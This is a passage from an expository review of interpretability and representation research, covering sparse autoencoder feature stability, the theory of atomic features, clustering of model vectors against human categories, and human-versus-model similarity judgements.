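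|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pictures (independent) | Two entries | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of pictures (independent) | Three entries | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of pictures | Two entries | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of pictures | Three entries | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The three-entry code is always sparser, but it is shorter only if trees and sidewalks appear together often enough. Minimising the number of bits therefore removes some unnecessary combinations and keeps others, much as the word-finding programs kept *what's that* as one unit.

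Compression alone would not produce readable units. In the earlier forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and colleagues note that a powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but then the meaning of each unit could depend on all the others. They rule this out by requiring that people can understand each unit separately and add the explanations together, which compression does not guarantee.

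### A theory of atomic features

Choosing the best dictionary from a set of candidates doesn't settle whether there is a correct one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start by assuming that there is. They postulate that a model represents every text x as

f(x) = A z(x),

where A contains M directions and z(x) contains the non-negative amounts of each, with at most K of them above zero. They call these directions and their activations atoms. To make sure that different sparse codes give clearly different representations, they also require

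‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The number is 2K because the difference between two codes with K active entries can have up to 2K.

Now suppose another dictionary, with m entries and at most k active, also reproduces f(x) exactly for every text and meets the same separation requirement. Peng and colleagues prove that it must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, if any one of these holds:

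- m = M and k = K;
- k < K;
- m < M and k < 2K.

If the atoms describe every text with at most 50 entries, no other dictionary can describe every text with at most 49, and any dictionary with fewer entries than the atomic one must use at least 100 for some text. The theorem allows larger dictionaries with the same K, since adding a redundant entry doesn't change K.

They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and has to describe each scene in very few words. The word "sidewalktree" would save effort. But a tree on its own would then have to be called a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is two words instead of one. Someone who needs to describe all the combinations does better with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

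The result of Peng and colleagues is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows any nonlinear decoder. Peng and colleagues assume a linear decoder and a sparse code, the kind of extra assumption the theorem shows is needed. They acknowledge that their result doesn't prove that atoms exist.

The least plausible condition is that every set of K atoms occurs together in some text, in varied enough amounts. Mutually exclusive features break this condition, since no text is written entirely in French and entirely in German. Nested features break it too, because a text about hash browns is always about food. The hash-brown direction can then absorb part of the food direction without changing the reconstruction, so the data no longer determine the directions. Under suitable conditions, the data still determine which texts activate each unit.

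### From the theorem to predictions

Nobody knows M for a real model, and any practical SAE is probably too small. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A dictionary of m entries recovers atom i, to any chosen accuracy, if

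pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Two atoms must sometimes occur apart, training must come reasonably close to the best possible reconstruction, and the limit on active entries must equal K.

Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more atoms, starting with the most common, but the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many. SAEs did much better than this in the researchers' simulations, and using a somewhat incorrect K did little harm.

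Peng and colleagues tested three predictions with TopK SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained the SAEs on 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

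**Entries should persist as dictionaries grow.** In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger sizes. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. More common features were more likely to persist.

**Dictionaries from different data should overlap.** The researchers trained SAEs on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, and between 26 and 59 per cent of the entries matched. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0 and never above 15 per cent.

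**Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.** For places, biological species and the first letters of words, the best single unit for each category generally improved as dictionaries grew. At every level of each hierarchy, the average was highest in the two largest dictionaries. Some general units disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries, a problem known as feature splitting, but returned in the largest.

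These results count against the view that an SAE's entries are arbitrary products of its size and training data. In spaces of more than 3,000 dimensions, unrelated directions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7 by chance. But nobody knows C, so the theory predicts only that "many" entries will match, and 70 per cent neither confirms nor refutes a particular number. A weaker theory, that SAEs find whatever is common in the data, would make similar predictions for the first two tests. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because they can rotate freely whenever several directions have similar variance.

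Matches between the two models were rarer. At a correlation threshold of 0.7 between activations, the largest dictionaries for Gemini and Nemotron shared about 11,000 features, or 8 per cent of their entries. At a threshold of 0.5, they shared about 27,000. Most entries had no match at either threshold, so they do not yet support the suggestion by Peng and colleagues that different models may share a set of "platonic atoms".

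### Recovering features that are known in advance

On real models, nobody can check the dictionary entries against the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made synthetic data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each item by adding up about 20 of them in random amounts. All the SAEs had the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

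In one version, all the features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 item in 16 to 1 in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in practice.

| Method | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK and the other two failing methods still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When the frequencies varied, all four methods explained about 71 per cent. An SAE can reconstruct data moderately well with mostly the wrong units, even when the data are sparse sums of fixed features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on the number of active entries per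 item allows fewer alternative solutions.

The results are less damaging to the atomic theory than they first appear. The recovery principle applies only to dictionaries with nearly the best possible reconstruction. The true features, with the right ones active, would explain much more than 71 per cent of the variance, so the failing methods were not near-optimal. Peng and colleagues also used TopK, the one method that worked. And the artificial data are crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs on the embedding models had at least 24 dimensions for each active entry. But the theory does not predict whether training will find a near-optimal dictionary, and in this experiment three popular methods did not, even when given the right settings.

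When features varied in frequency, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones, as the recovery principle predicts. The recovery looks better if each feature is weighted by how often it occurs. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activations, and the most common 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. But this better result is little help to someone looking for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model is about to do something dangerous.

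### Different seeds and different amounts of data

If a layer has one correct dictionary and training finds it, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

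For a small model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 entries shared 42 per cent of them. Across nine runs, about 35 per cent of the entries in an average run had no counterpart in any other. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 entries shared 30 per cent. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew or as more entries became active, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

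Their result and Peng and colleagues' 70 per cent measure different things. Peng and colleagues asked whether entries from a small dictionary reappear in larger ones, and did not compare encoder directions. They also studied vectors for whole texts instead of activations for single tokens. The number of shared entries can rise while the shared proportion falls, so Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries diverge as they grow may not conflict with Peng and colleagues' recommendation of larger ones. This happens in the square-root example, where the guaranteed atoms grow in number but make up a shrinking fraction of the dictionary.

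How often an entry is active explains part of the disagreement between runs. The most active entries in Paulo and Belrose's base run appeared in all eight of the others, and the least active appeared in none. But many entries unique to one run were active more often than typical shared ones.

The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, they used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose.

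| Training tokens | BatchTopK entries shared with reference | ReLU entries shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and, in many cases, barely distinguishable from it at 25 million. Someone who watched only the reconstruction error would have stopped training long before the dictionary entries stabilized. The measured agreement between dictionaries may also be higher than independent runs would produce. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched entries have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

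The ReLU design also looked more stable than TopK when Paulo and Belrose varied the seed, but TopK was the best at finding the true features in the artificial data. The experiments used different data, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, agreement between runs doesn't establish correctness. A method can give the same wrong answer every time, for instance because its penalty always favours the same combination of features.

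Entries that differ between runs may still reflect shared structure rather than noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. Two runs may find the same plane but choose different axes within it, as with the rotated size and brightness. If that is right, sparsity determines the units in some parts of a model's activation space and only the subspace in others.

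### Stable units and human concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a reason why recovered units might also be human concepts. Different languages have words for many of the same things, such as *knee*, *river*, *red* and *to drink*. If people and models both rely on sparse descriptions, they may end up with the same atoms. Some of the features shared by the paper's two embedding models have familiar descriptions, including "mechanical bearings" and "trade tariffs and protectionism".

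The theorem doesn't establish this idea, because it concerns different dictionaries for one representation f, and a person may represent the world differently. People also share bodies, needs and surroundings, which could give languages similar words even without pressure towards sparse codes. As with colour names, the models could also have learned the concepts from human writing.

An entry's interpretability is only partly related to its stability across runs. Paulo and Belrose found that entries appearing in more runs tended to have descriptions that better predicted when they were active, but the descriptions of some entries unique to one run also predicted this very well. One such entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. People can easily understand that concept, though few would have had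 it beforehand. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random, frozen weights score nearly as well as trained ones on several standard tests.

A method can recover features that have no human meaning. In the artificial data, the 3,200 true features were random directions that stood for nothing, and TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them when they all occurred equally often.

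## Comparing learned clusters with human categories

The simplest test for a match with human concepts starts with words or pictures that people have sorted into categories. Researchers take the vector that a model uses for each item, and a clustering program groups the vectors without using the categories. Researchers then measure how well the clusters agree with the human categories.

K-means is a common clustering program. The researcher picks the number of clusters, K, and the program looks for K groups whose members lie close to their group's average. It alternates between assigning each item to the nearest average and recalculating the averages. Only the distances between vectors matter, so rotating the whole space does not change the clusters, and k-means avoids the ambiguity of axes that affects autoencoders. However, the researcher's program forms the clusters, not the model. Good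 agreement with human categories means that the model puts items of the same category near each other, but it is not evidence that the model uses the categories for anything.

### Correcting for chance

Raw mutual information rewards mere splitting. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

AMI = (I − E) / (½[H(U) + H(V)] − E)

Here I is the mutual information between the clusters U and the categories V, and H is entropy. E is the average of I over all ways of shuffling the items among clusters of the same sizes. Perfect agreement scores 1 and shuffled clusters average 0. Leaving out E gives normalised mutual information (NMI).

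The table compares four ways of clustering a dolphin, a horse, an anchor and a plough with the human division into animals and tools.

| Clusters | Mutual information (bits) | NMI | E (bits) | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, horse / anchor, plough | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dolphin, horse, anchor / plough | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Dolphin, anchor / horse, plough | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| Each item alone | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

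If three items are clustered together and one is left out, the clusters carry 0.31 bits whichever item that is, so the correction reduces the score to zero. It does the same when each item has its own cluster.

The correction for chance matters for realistic lists too. Suppose 48 words fall into eight categories of six, and a program assigns them at random to eight clusters of six. On average, the clusters would share 0.91 bits of information with the categories, out of a possible 3, so random clustering would give an NMI of about 0.30.

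### More than forty models and 1,049 items

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran this test on more than 40 models. They digitised 48 items from a 1973 study by Rosch, 552 from her 1975 study, and 449 from *Natural categories*, the 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which students disagreed about bookends. The combined set has 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The test requires a model's internal vectors, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5.

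The researchers took word vectors from a model's input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every context, and from its later layers, which take context into account. For the later layers, they put each word into a neutral sentence, such as "This is a robin." They set K to the number of human categories, ran k-means at every layer, and reported the layer whose clusters best matched those categories.

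AMI averaged about 0.55 at the best layer, and every model did better than chance. BERT-large, an early language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of each position, while most current language models are decoders, which use only the earlier words to predict the next one. Encoders also did better in a smaller comparison of model families with similar training data, though Shani and colleagues accept that other differences could remain. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that learn one vector per word from nearby words, scored close to the best layers of modern models.

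Using the human categories to pick the best layer raises the models' scores a little, but with hundreds of items, that selection alone could hardly produce 0.55. The figures for the input layer are a bigger problem. Their average is about 0.45 in the main text, but the highest value in the appendix table is 0.29, and BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 there. The table omits Word2Vec and GloVe, but adding two models could not raise the average that far. The table also lists negative NMI values, which are impossible. Someone should recompute these numbers before relying on them.

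It is also hard to know how good 0.55 is without a figure for how well two people sorting the same items would agree.

Within categories, the models agreed with people much less. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to that of its category name, such as *robin* and *bird*, and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. These are the results for some of the input layers:

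| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (learned from captioned images) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

With 48 items, a correlation must reach nearly 0.3 to differ reliably from zero. At the layer where BERT's clusters best fitted the human categories, its typicality correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which layers that separate categories well lose the structure inside them.

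That may be right, but a decoder could hold information about typicality in a form that similarity between two vectors misses. When the tokenizer splits a word, the word's input-layer vector is just an average over the pieces. Llama's tokenizer cuts the items into 2.2 pieces on average, but Shani and colleagues found no link between the number of pieces and their results.

They also measured AMI at 57 training checkpoints of one decoder, OLMo-7B. AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, which was 80 per cent of its final value. The paper calls this a tenth of training, but 100,000 out of 557,000 steps is 18 per cent. Over the remaining steps AMI rose slowly, while the best layer moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

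### Do models compress more efficiently than people?

The boldest claim in the paper is that language models compress more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues score a set of clusters C by

L = I(X;C) + β × spread,

where lower is better. The complexity I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. For N items in clusters of sizes n_c,

I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c,

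so only the sizes of the clusters matter. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster, and they set its weight β to 1. The k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories for every model and every K they tried. They conclude that models go for statistical compression, while people keep apparently inefficient categories because these support flexible reasoning.

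However, the human categories were almost certain to have more spread than the k-means clusters, because spread is measured on the model's own vectors and k-means searches for the groups that minimize it. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and people group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11. With two clusters, the least spread comes from grouping 0 with 1 and 10 with 11.

| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Spread | L |
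|---|---|---|---|
| K-means: {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| People: {0, 10} and {1, 11} | 1 | 25 | 26 |

The people may have sorted by the last digit, which is a legitimate regularity. If distances were based only on the last digit, the items would be at 0, 1, 0 and 1. The human groups would then have a spread of 0 and the k-means groups a spread of 0.25, so the people would look more efficient.

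Human categories could occasionally score better than a model's own clusters, because k-means sometimes stops at a poor solution and groups of unequal size have lower complexity. But a worse score doesn't show anything specific to people, because another model's clusters would usually score worse too. A fairer test would score both the human categories and another model's clusters in the same model's space. No published reply to the paper seems to do this.

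The score also adds bits to squared distances, so it depends on the scale of the vectors. Dividing every position in the example by 10 doesn't change either grouping, but it shrinks the gap between their scores from 24.75 to 0.25.

Research on colour names reaches the opposite conclusion, that human categories are close to optimal, mostly because it measures meaning differently. Imel and Zaslavsky, for example, take meanings from a perceptual colour space, not from a language model's vectors. The standard of success also differs. Human colour systems also fall short of the optimum, but researchers call them efficient because the gap is small. Shani and colleagues consider only whether human categories score worse, and by that standard the colour systems would count as inefficient too.

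### Does training itself compress?

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on compression, without using human categories. It measures how much information a model's vectors carry about the text the model has just read (complexity) and about the text that follows (expressivity). A model that kept only what helps prediction would have equal amounts of both, so the study divides expressivity by complexity and treats 1 as optimal.

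Estimating information in vectors with thousands of dimensions is difficult. Conklin and colleagues scale each vector to length 1, compare it with a set of random directions, and turn the similarities into probabilities. They average these over 10,000 samples of web text and calculate the entropy of the result. If the entropy is much lower among vectors for the same token than among all vectors, the vectors carry a lot of information about which token they represent.

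The vectors of OLMo 2 7B first gained information about upcoming text. As the model's prediction error levelled off, they slowly lost information about the input, and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter version completed only the first phase and then drifted away from the optimum. Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks.

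This is decent evidence that larger language models discard information as they train. "Optimal" is a little strong, because Conklin and colleagues note that their simple limit is generally looser than the true information-bottleneck curve. Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and a benchmark of general knowledge, but L measures something else. With 13 models, they could also have missed any correlation below about 0.55.

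The ratio also does not show which units a model has learned. The comparison directions are random, so rotating all the vectors would leave the expected result unchanged. Timing is another reason for caution, because OLMo-7B reached most of its agreement with human categories early in training. If its phases resemble those of OLMo 2, much of that agreement may have developed while the vectors were still gaining information, before the long phase of compression.

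### Categories inside categories

K-means produces a single layer of groups, whereas human categories are nested. This difference can lower AMI even when the model makes no mistakes. If the twelve things from the opening example are split into sea animals, land animals, sea tools and land tools, no group mixes animals with tools, but the AMI with the division into animals and tools is only 0.60 because the split is finer.

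*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's uncertainty to test levels of abstraction. The method places the model's probability for each answer at the bottom of a human-written hierarchy, then gives each higher category the sum of the probabilities below it. The value for *flower*, for example, is the sum of the probabilities for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.

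Suppose a classifier is given a picture of a rose and assigns probabilities of 0.4 to rose, 0.3 to tulip, 0.2 to poppy and 0.1 to apple. Its uncertainty is 1.85 bits. Grouping the labels into broader categories, such as flowers, reduces this to 0.47 bits, because flowers have 0.9 of the probability. Another classifier assigns 0.4 to rose, 0.3 to lobster, 0.2 to sweet pepper and 0.1 to tulip. Its uncertainty is also 1.85 bits, but the same grouping only reduces it to 1.49, and it seems to confuse things because they are red more than because they are botanically similar.

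Boggust and colleagues measure how much of a model's confusion disappears one level up the human hierarchy, and call this the abstraction match. They also count how often the model confuses particular concepts, and measure which parts of the hierarchy it favours. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, most of an image classifier's mistakes did not follow the hierarchy. The classifier separated pictures by visual properties such as colour, while the hierarchy groups them by biology and what things are for.

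The classifier learned from labelled pictures, so this isn't a test of unsupervised learning. But a label such as *rose* doesn't indicate that roses and tulips are both flowers, and the classifier apparently learned little of the hierarchy on its own. Flaws in the hierarchy may also cause mismatches. When four medical experts applied the method to a hospital data set, they found that the data set's disease labels did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification. Boggust and colleagues suggest that some mismatches are reasons to revise the human hierarchy.

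### Categories already in the data

The earlier problem with colour names also affects every clustering result from language models because, as *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the models get all their information from text that people produced. Some of that text states human categories explicitly, as in "robins and other birds", and any good compressor would learn them because they help predict what people write.

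The test items make a match with human categories even easier. Each item is a word or short phrase, so people had already separated robins from sparrows before the model saw any data. Clustering tests only whether the model groups these existing concepts into the same larger categories that people use. Word2Vec's good scores fit this explanation, since it learns from little more than which words appear near each other.

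Collections of photographs have a milder version of the problem. ImageNet contains more than a million pictures gathered to fill 1,000 named categories. A model that never sees the names still learns from pictures that people chose because they fit those categories.

### Learning from a camera on a child's head

Video from a child's point of view avoids much of this selection. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 31 months. That is about 40 days of visual experience, at 12 waking hours a day. The researchers trained networks on each child's video separately and on all three children's video together, without labels or speech.

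Their most successful training method, DINO, shows a network differently altered copies of the same frame and rewards it for representing them similarly. They then froze the network and, for most of the nine evaluation tasks, trained a linear classifier on its representations. The tasks included recognising objects and places, and marking where objects are in a picture. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the scores achieved by a network trained on all of ImageNet, also without labels.

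| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6 |

A network trained on child S's video closed about 63 per cent of the gap between the untrained score and the ImageNet score, and the other two children's results were similar. This is impressive for such blurry and repetitive data. But the linear classifiers learned from labels, so their success means that human categories are easy to read off the representations, not that the categories would emerge as clusters. Similarly, a linear readout could perfectly recover a disc's size from the rotated code, even though no single unit in that code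 matches size.

Two other results come closer to a clustering test. In one, Orhan and Lake averaged the representations of the pictures in each ImageNet class and plotted the 1,000 averages. Kinds of dog lay near each other, as did kinds of bird, vehicle, clothing and food. An untrained network produced much less of this structure, or none. However, the averages start from human classes, and readers have to judge the plot by eye, without an adjusted mutual information (AMI) score.

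They also looked up the nearest neighbours of single pictures, which doesn't require any classes. The neighbours of an elephant included dogs, primates and other mammals, and those of a thatched roof included hay rolls, which have a similar texture. In the untrained network, neighbours mostly shared a colour.

The networks gave more weight to backgrounds than the one trained on ImageNet and were worse at recognising an object in new surroundings. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet also gave less weight to objects, so Orhan and Lake suspect that a learner needs to see things against many different backgrounds, and a child's home has rather few.

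It is less clear how far these results support compression in particular. DINO is not trained to rebuild the frame, and its programmers choose the alterations, such as cropping and shifting the colours, which builds in an assumption about which differences don't matter. A method that rebuilds hidden patches of the picture is closer to lossy compression, but it performed worst of the three that Orhan and Lake tried. They also trained a model to predict the codewords of a frame one after another, which is compression in the strict sense. Given the top half of a picture, it usually continued the colour, texture and rough outline correctly, but it did poorly on details such as a dog's legs.

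A later model, CVCL (2024), learned from recordings of one child's experience to match video frames with transcripts of what people said to the child. It used 61 hours of recordings, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) reports that CVCL did about as well as models like CLIP on scenes from the child's own video. CVCL was fairly weak on pictures of single objects against a white background, even for categories in its training data.

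In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake then used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data and covered all three children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) notes that the word learning held up across the children and several model designs. But a parent who says "ball" while the child looks at one is supplying a label, so these models are weaker evidence about learning without human categories than models trained only on silent video. Even silent video has some human influence, since homes are full of things that people made for a purpose and the child decides where to look.

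Children and networks can also learn different things from the same examples. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, showed six pairs of made-up objects to 24 children aged 5 to 7 and to an image network, naming the category in only some pairs. When one pair was named and the pairs were easy to compare, the children scored 100 per cent on categories based on shape and 69 per cent on those based on size. The network scored 53 per cent on shape and 91 per cent on size, although, unlike the children, it was told whether the two objects in each unnamed pair belonged together.

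## Comparing similarity structure, between models and people and between models

Sorting items into clusters discards most of what a model encodes about how similar they are. If robins, sparrows and penguins are in one cluster, a score based on the clusters is the same whether the model places robins nearer to sparrows or to penguins. Researchers can keep this information by comparing the similarities directly.

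### Representational similarity analysis

The usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. Researchers take a set of items and calculate how similar each pair is in one system, for example from the angle between a model's vectors for the two items. They do the same for another system, which can be a second model, a brain or a group of people, and correlate the two lists of similarities. Rotating all of a model's vectors together affects neither RSA nor k-means, so RSA cannot show which units two systems share.

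Suppose people and a model rate the similarity of four things as follows:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, horse | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Anchor, plough | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dolphin, anchor | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Horse, plough | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dolphin, plough | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Horse, anchor | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlation is 0.35, but the people's similarity ratings depend mainly on whether something is an animal or a tool, and the model's depend mainly on whether it belongs at sea or on land. The correlation is positive only because both sets of ratings are low for the two pairs that differ in both respects, and without those pairs it would be −1.

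### Choosing the odd one out

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Given a dolphin, a horse and an anchor, the people in the example would pick the anchor and the model would pick the horse. The people and the model would disagree on all four possible triplets, although their ratings correlate positively.

The largest collection of such judgements uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. These objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so researchers collect judgements on only a sample. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used 1.45 million judgements, and the current collection has 4.7 million, or 0.44 per cent of the possible triplets. The third object in each triplet provides a context for comparing the other two, and stands in for the many situations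 in which people might meet them. The similarity of two objects is then the proportion of third objects that people choose as the odd one out when shown with that pair.

Avitan and Golan (2025) point out in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that two people who judge the same random triplet agree on the answer only about two-thirds of the time. A random guess is right a third of the time, so a model's accuracy on single judgements has to fall in a fairly narrow range.

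To find out what the judgements depend on, researchers give each object i a short list of numbers, yᵢ, and assume that people keep i and j together with probability

exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ·yₖ) + exp(yⱼ·yₖ)],

where k is the third object. Suppose there are three dimensions, for animals, tools and the sea. A dolphin is (1.5, 0, 1), a horse is (1.5, 0, 0) and an anchor is (0, 1.5, 1). The products are 2.25 for dolphin and horse, 1 for dolphin and anchor, and 0 for horse and anchor. The formula then predicts that about 72 per cent of people will pick the anchor as the odd one out, and about 21 per cent the horse.

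A computer program works backwards from the choices to the numbers. The version that Mahner, Muttenthaler and their colleagues used starts with random values on 150 dimensions and adjusts the values to make the observed choices more probable. It also pushes most of the values towards zero and drops any dimension on which nearly all objects have values close to zero.

The choices alone cannot determine the dimensions, because rotating the dimensions leaves every product the same. The program therefore allows no negative numbers. Rotating the animal and tool dimensions by 45 degrees would give the anchor a negative value, so the rule excludes that rotation. This rule and the preference for zeros tend to produce dimensions that people can describe. The dimensions are therefore a useful summary of someone's choices, but the procedure does not show that a brain or a network computes with them.

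### An image classifier and people

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) fitted dimensions to odd-one-out choices from people and from VGG-16, an image classifier. To get the classifier's choices, they took its activations near the output for 24,102 pictures of THINGS objects. In each of 20 million random triplets, they found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. The fits gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

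The similarities correlated at 0.55 between people and VGG-16, but the dimensions behind them differed. Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly semantic (such as food), mainly visual (such as round or green), a mixture, or unclear, without knowing where it came from. Most human dimensions were semantic, while many more of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Four other networks had the same visual bias. The experts also found VGG-16's dimensions harder to interpret than the human ones.

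The best pair of human and network dimensions correlated at 0.80. Mahner and colleagues also generated pictures that strongly activated chosen dimensions, and edited the colour, shape and background of existing pictures, and the results largely fitted the labels people had given. But they found that the network's "animal" dimension was less like the human one than its strongest examples made it seem. It had very low values for some animals and high values for some cages, mesh and natural objects.

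VGG-16 was trained on pictures labelled with 1,000 categories, so comparing it with people gives no direct evidence about unsupervised learning. The comparison is still informative, because training on category names ought to favour semantic dimensions. It may also exaggerate the difference between people and networks, because people judging similarity can use everything they know about an object. Mahner and colleagues allow that human vision might rely more on visual properties when people are simply recognising an object.

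### Asking language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the question directly to two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 chose among written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 chose among pictures. Each made 4.7 million choices, and the researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number in earlier work on people.

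The study compares the similarities predicted from each system's dimensions with its own choices for 48 objects. The correlations are 0.71 for ChatGPT, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people. They show that 66 dimensions summarise the choices well, but they don't measure agreement between models and people.

The content of the dimensions is better evidence of a match. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things, while the models had narrower categories such as headwear and livestock. So the language models gave less weight to appearance than people did, whereas the image classifiers gave it more weight.

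The models' answers may not reflect their internal similarities very closely. For two open models, Du and colleagues compared the answers with the distances between the models' vectors:

| Model | Correlation with people, from answers | Correlation with people, from vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (text and images) | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (text) | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Qwen2-VL's answers correlated at only 0.38 with its own vectors, so they matched people's judgements better than they matched the model's internal distances. As with colour names, the model may have learned much of what it answers from human writing. The 0.70 correlation is therefore good evidence that the model behaves like people on this task, but weak evidence that compression arranged its representations in a human-like way.

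### Broad and narrow categories

A single average can also hide differences between levels of abstraction. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) collected human judgements of three kinds of triplet: pictures from three very different categories, three pictures from one category, and triplets that tested the boundary between two categories. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model made the most common human choice.

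| Triplets | Agreement among people | Original models | After training on human-like judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad categories | 62 | 36–57 | 66–69 |
| One category | 66 | 46–63 | 59–63 |
| Category boundary | 89 | mostly 82–94 | up to 93 |

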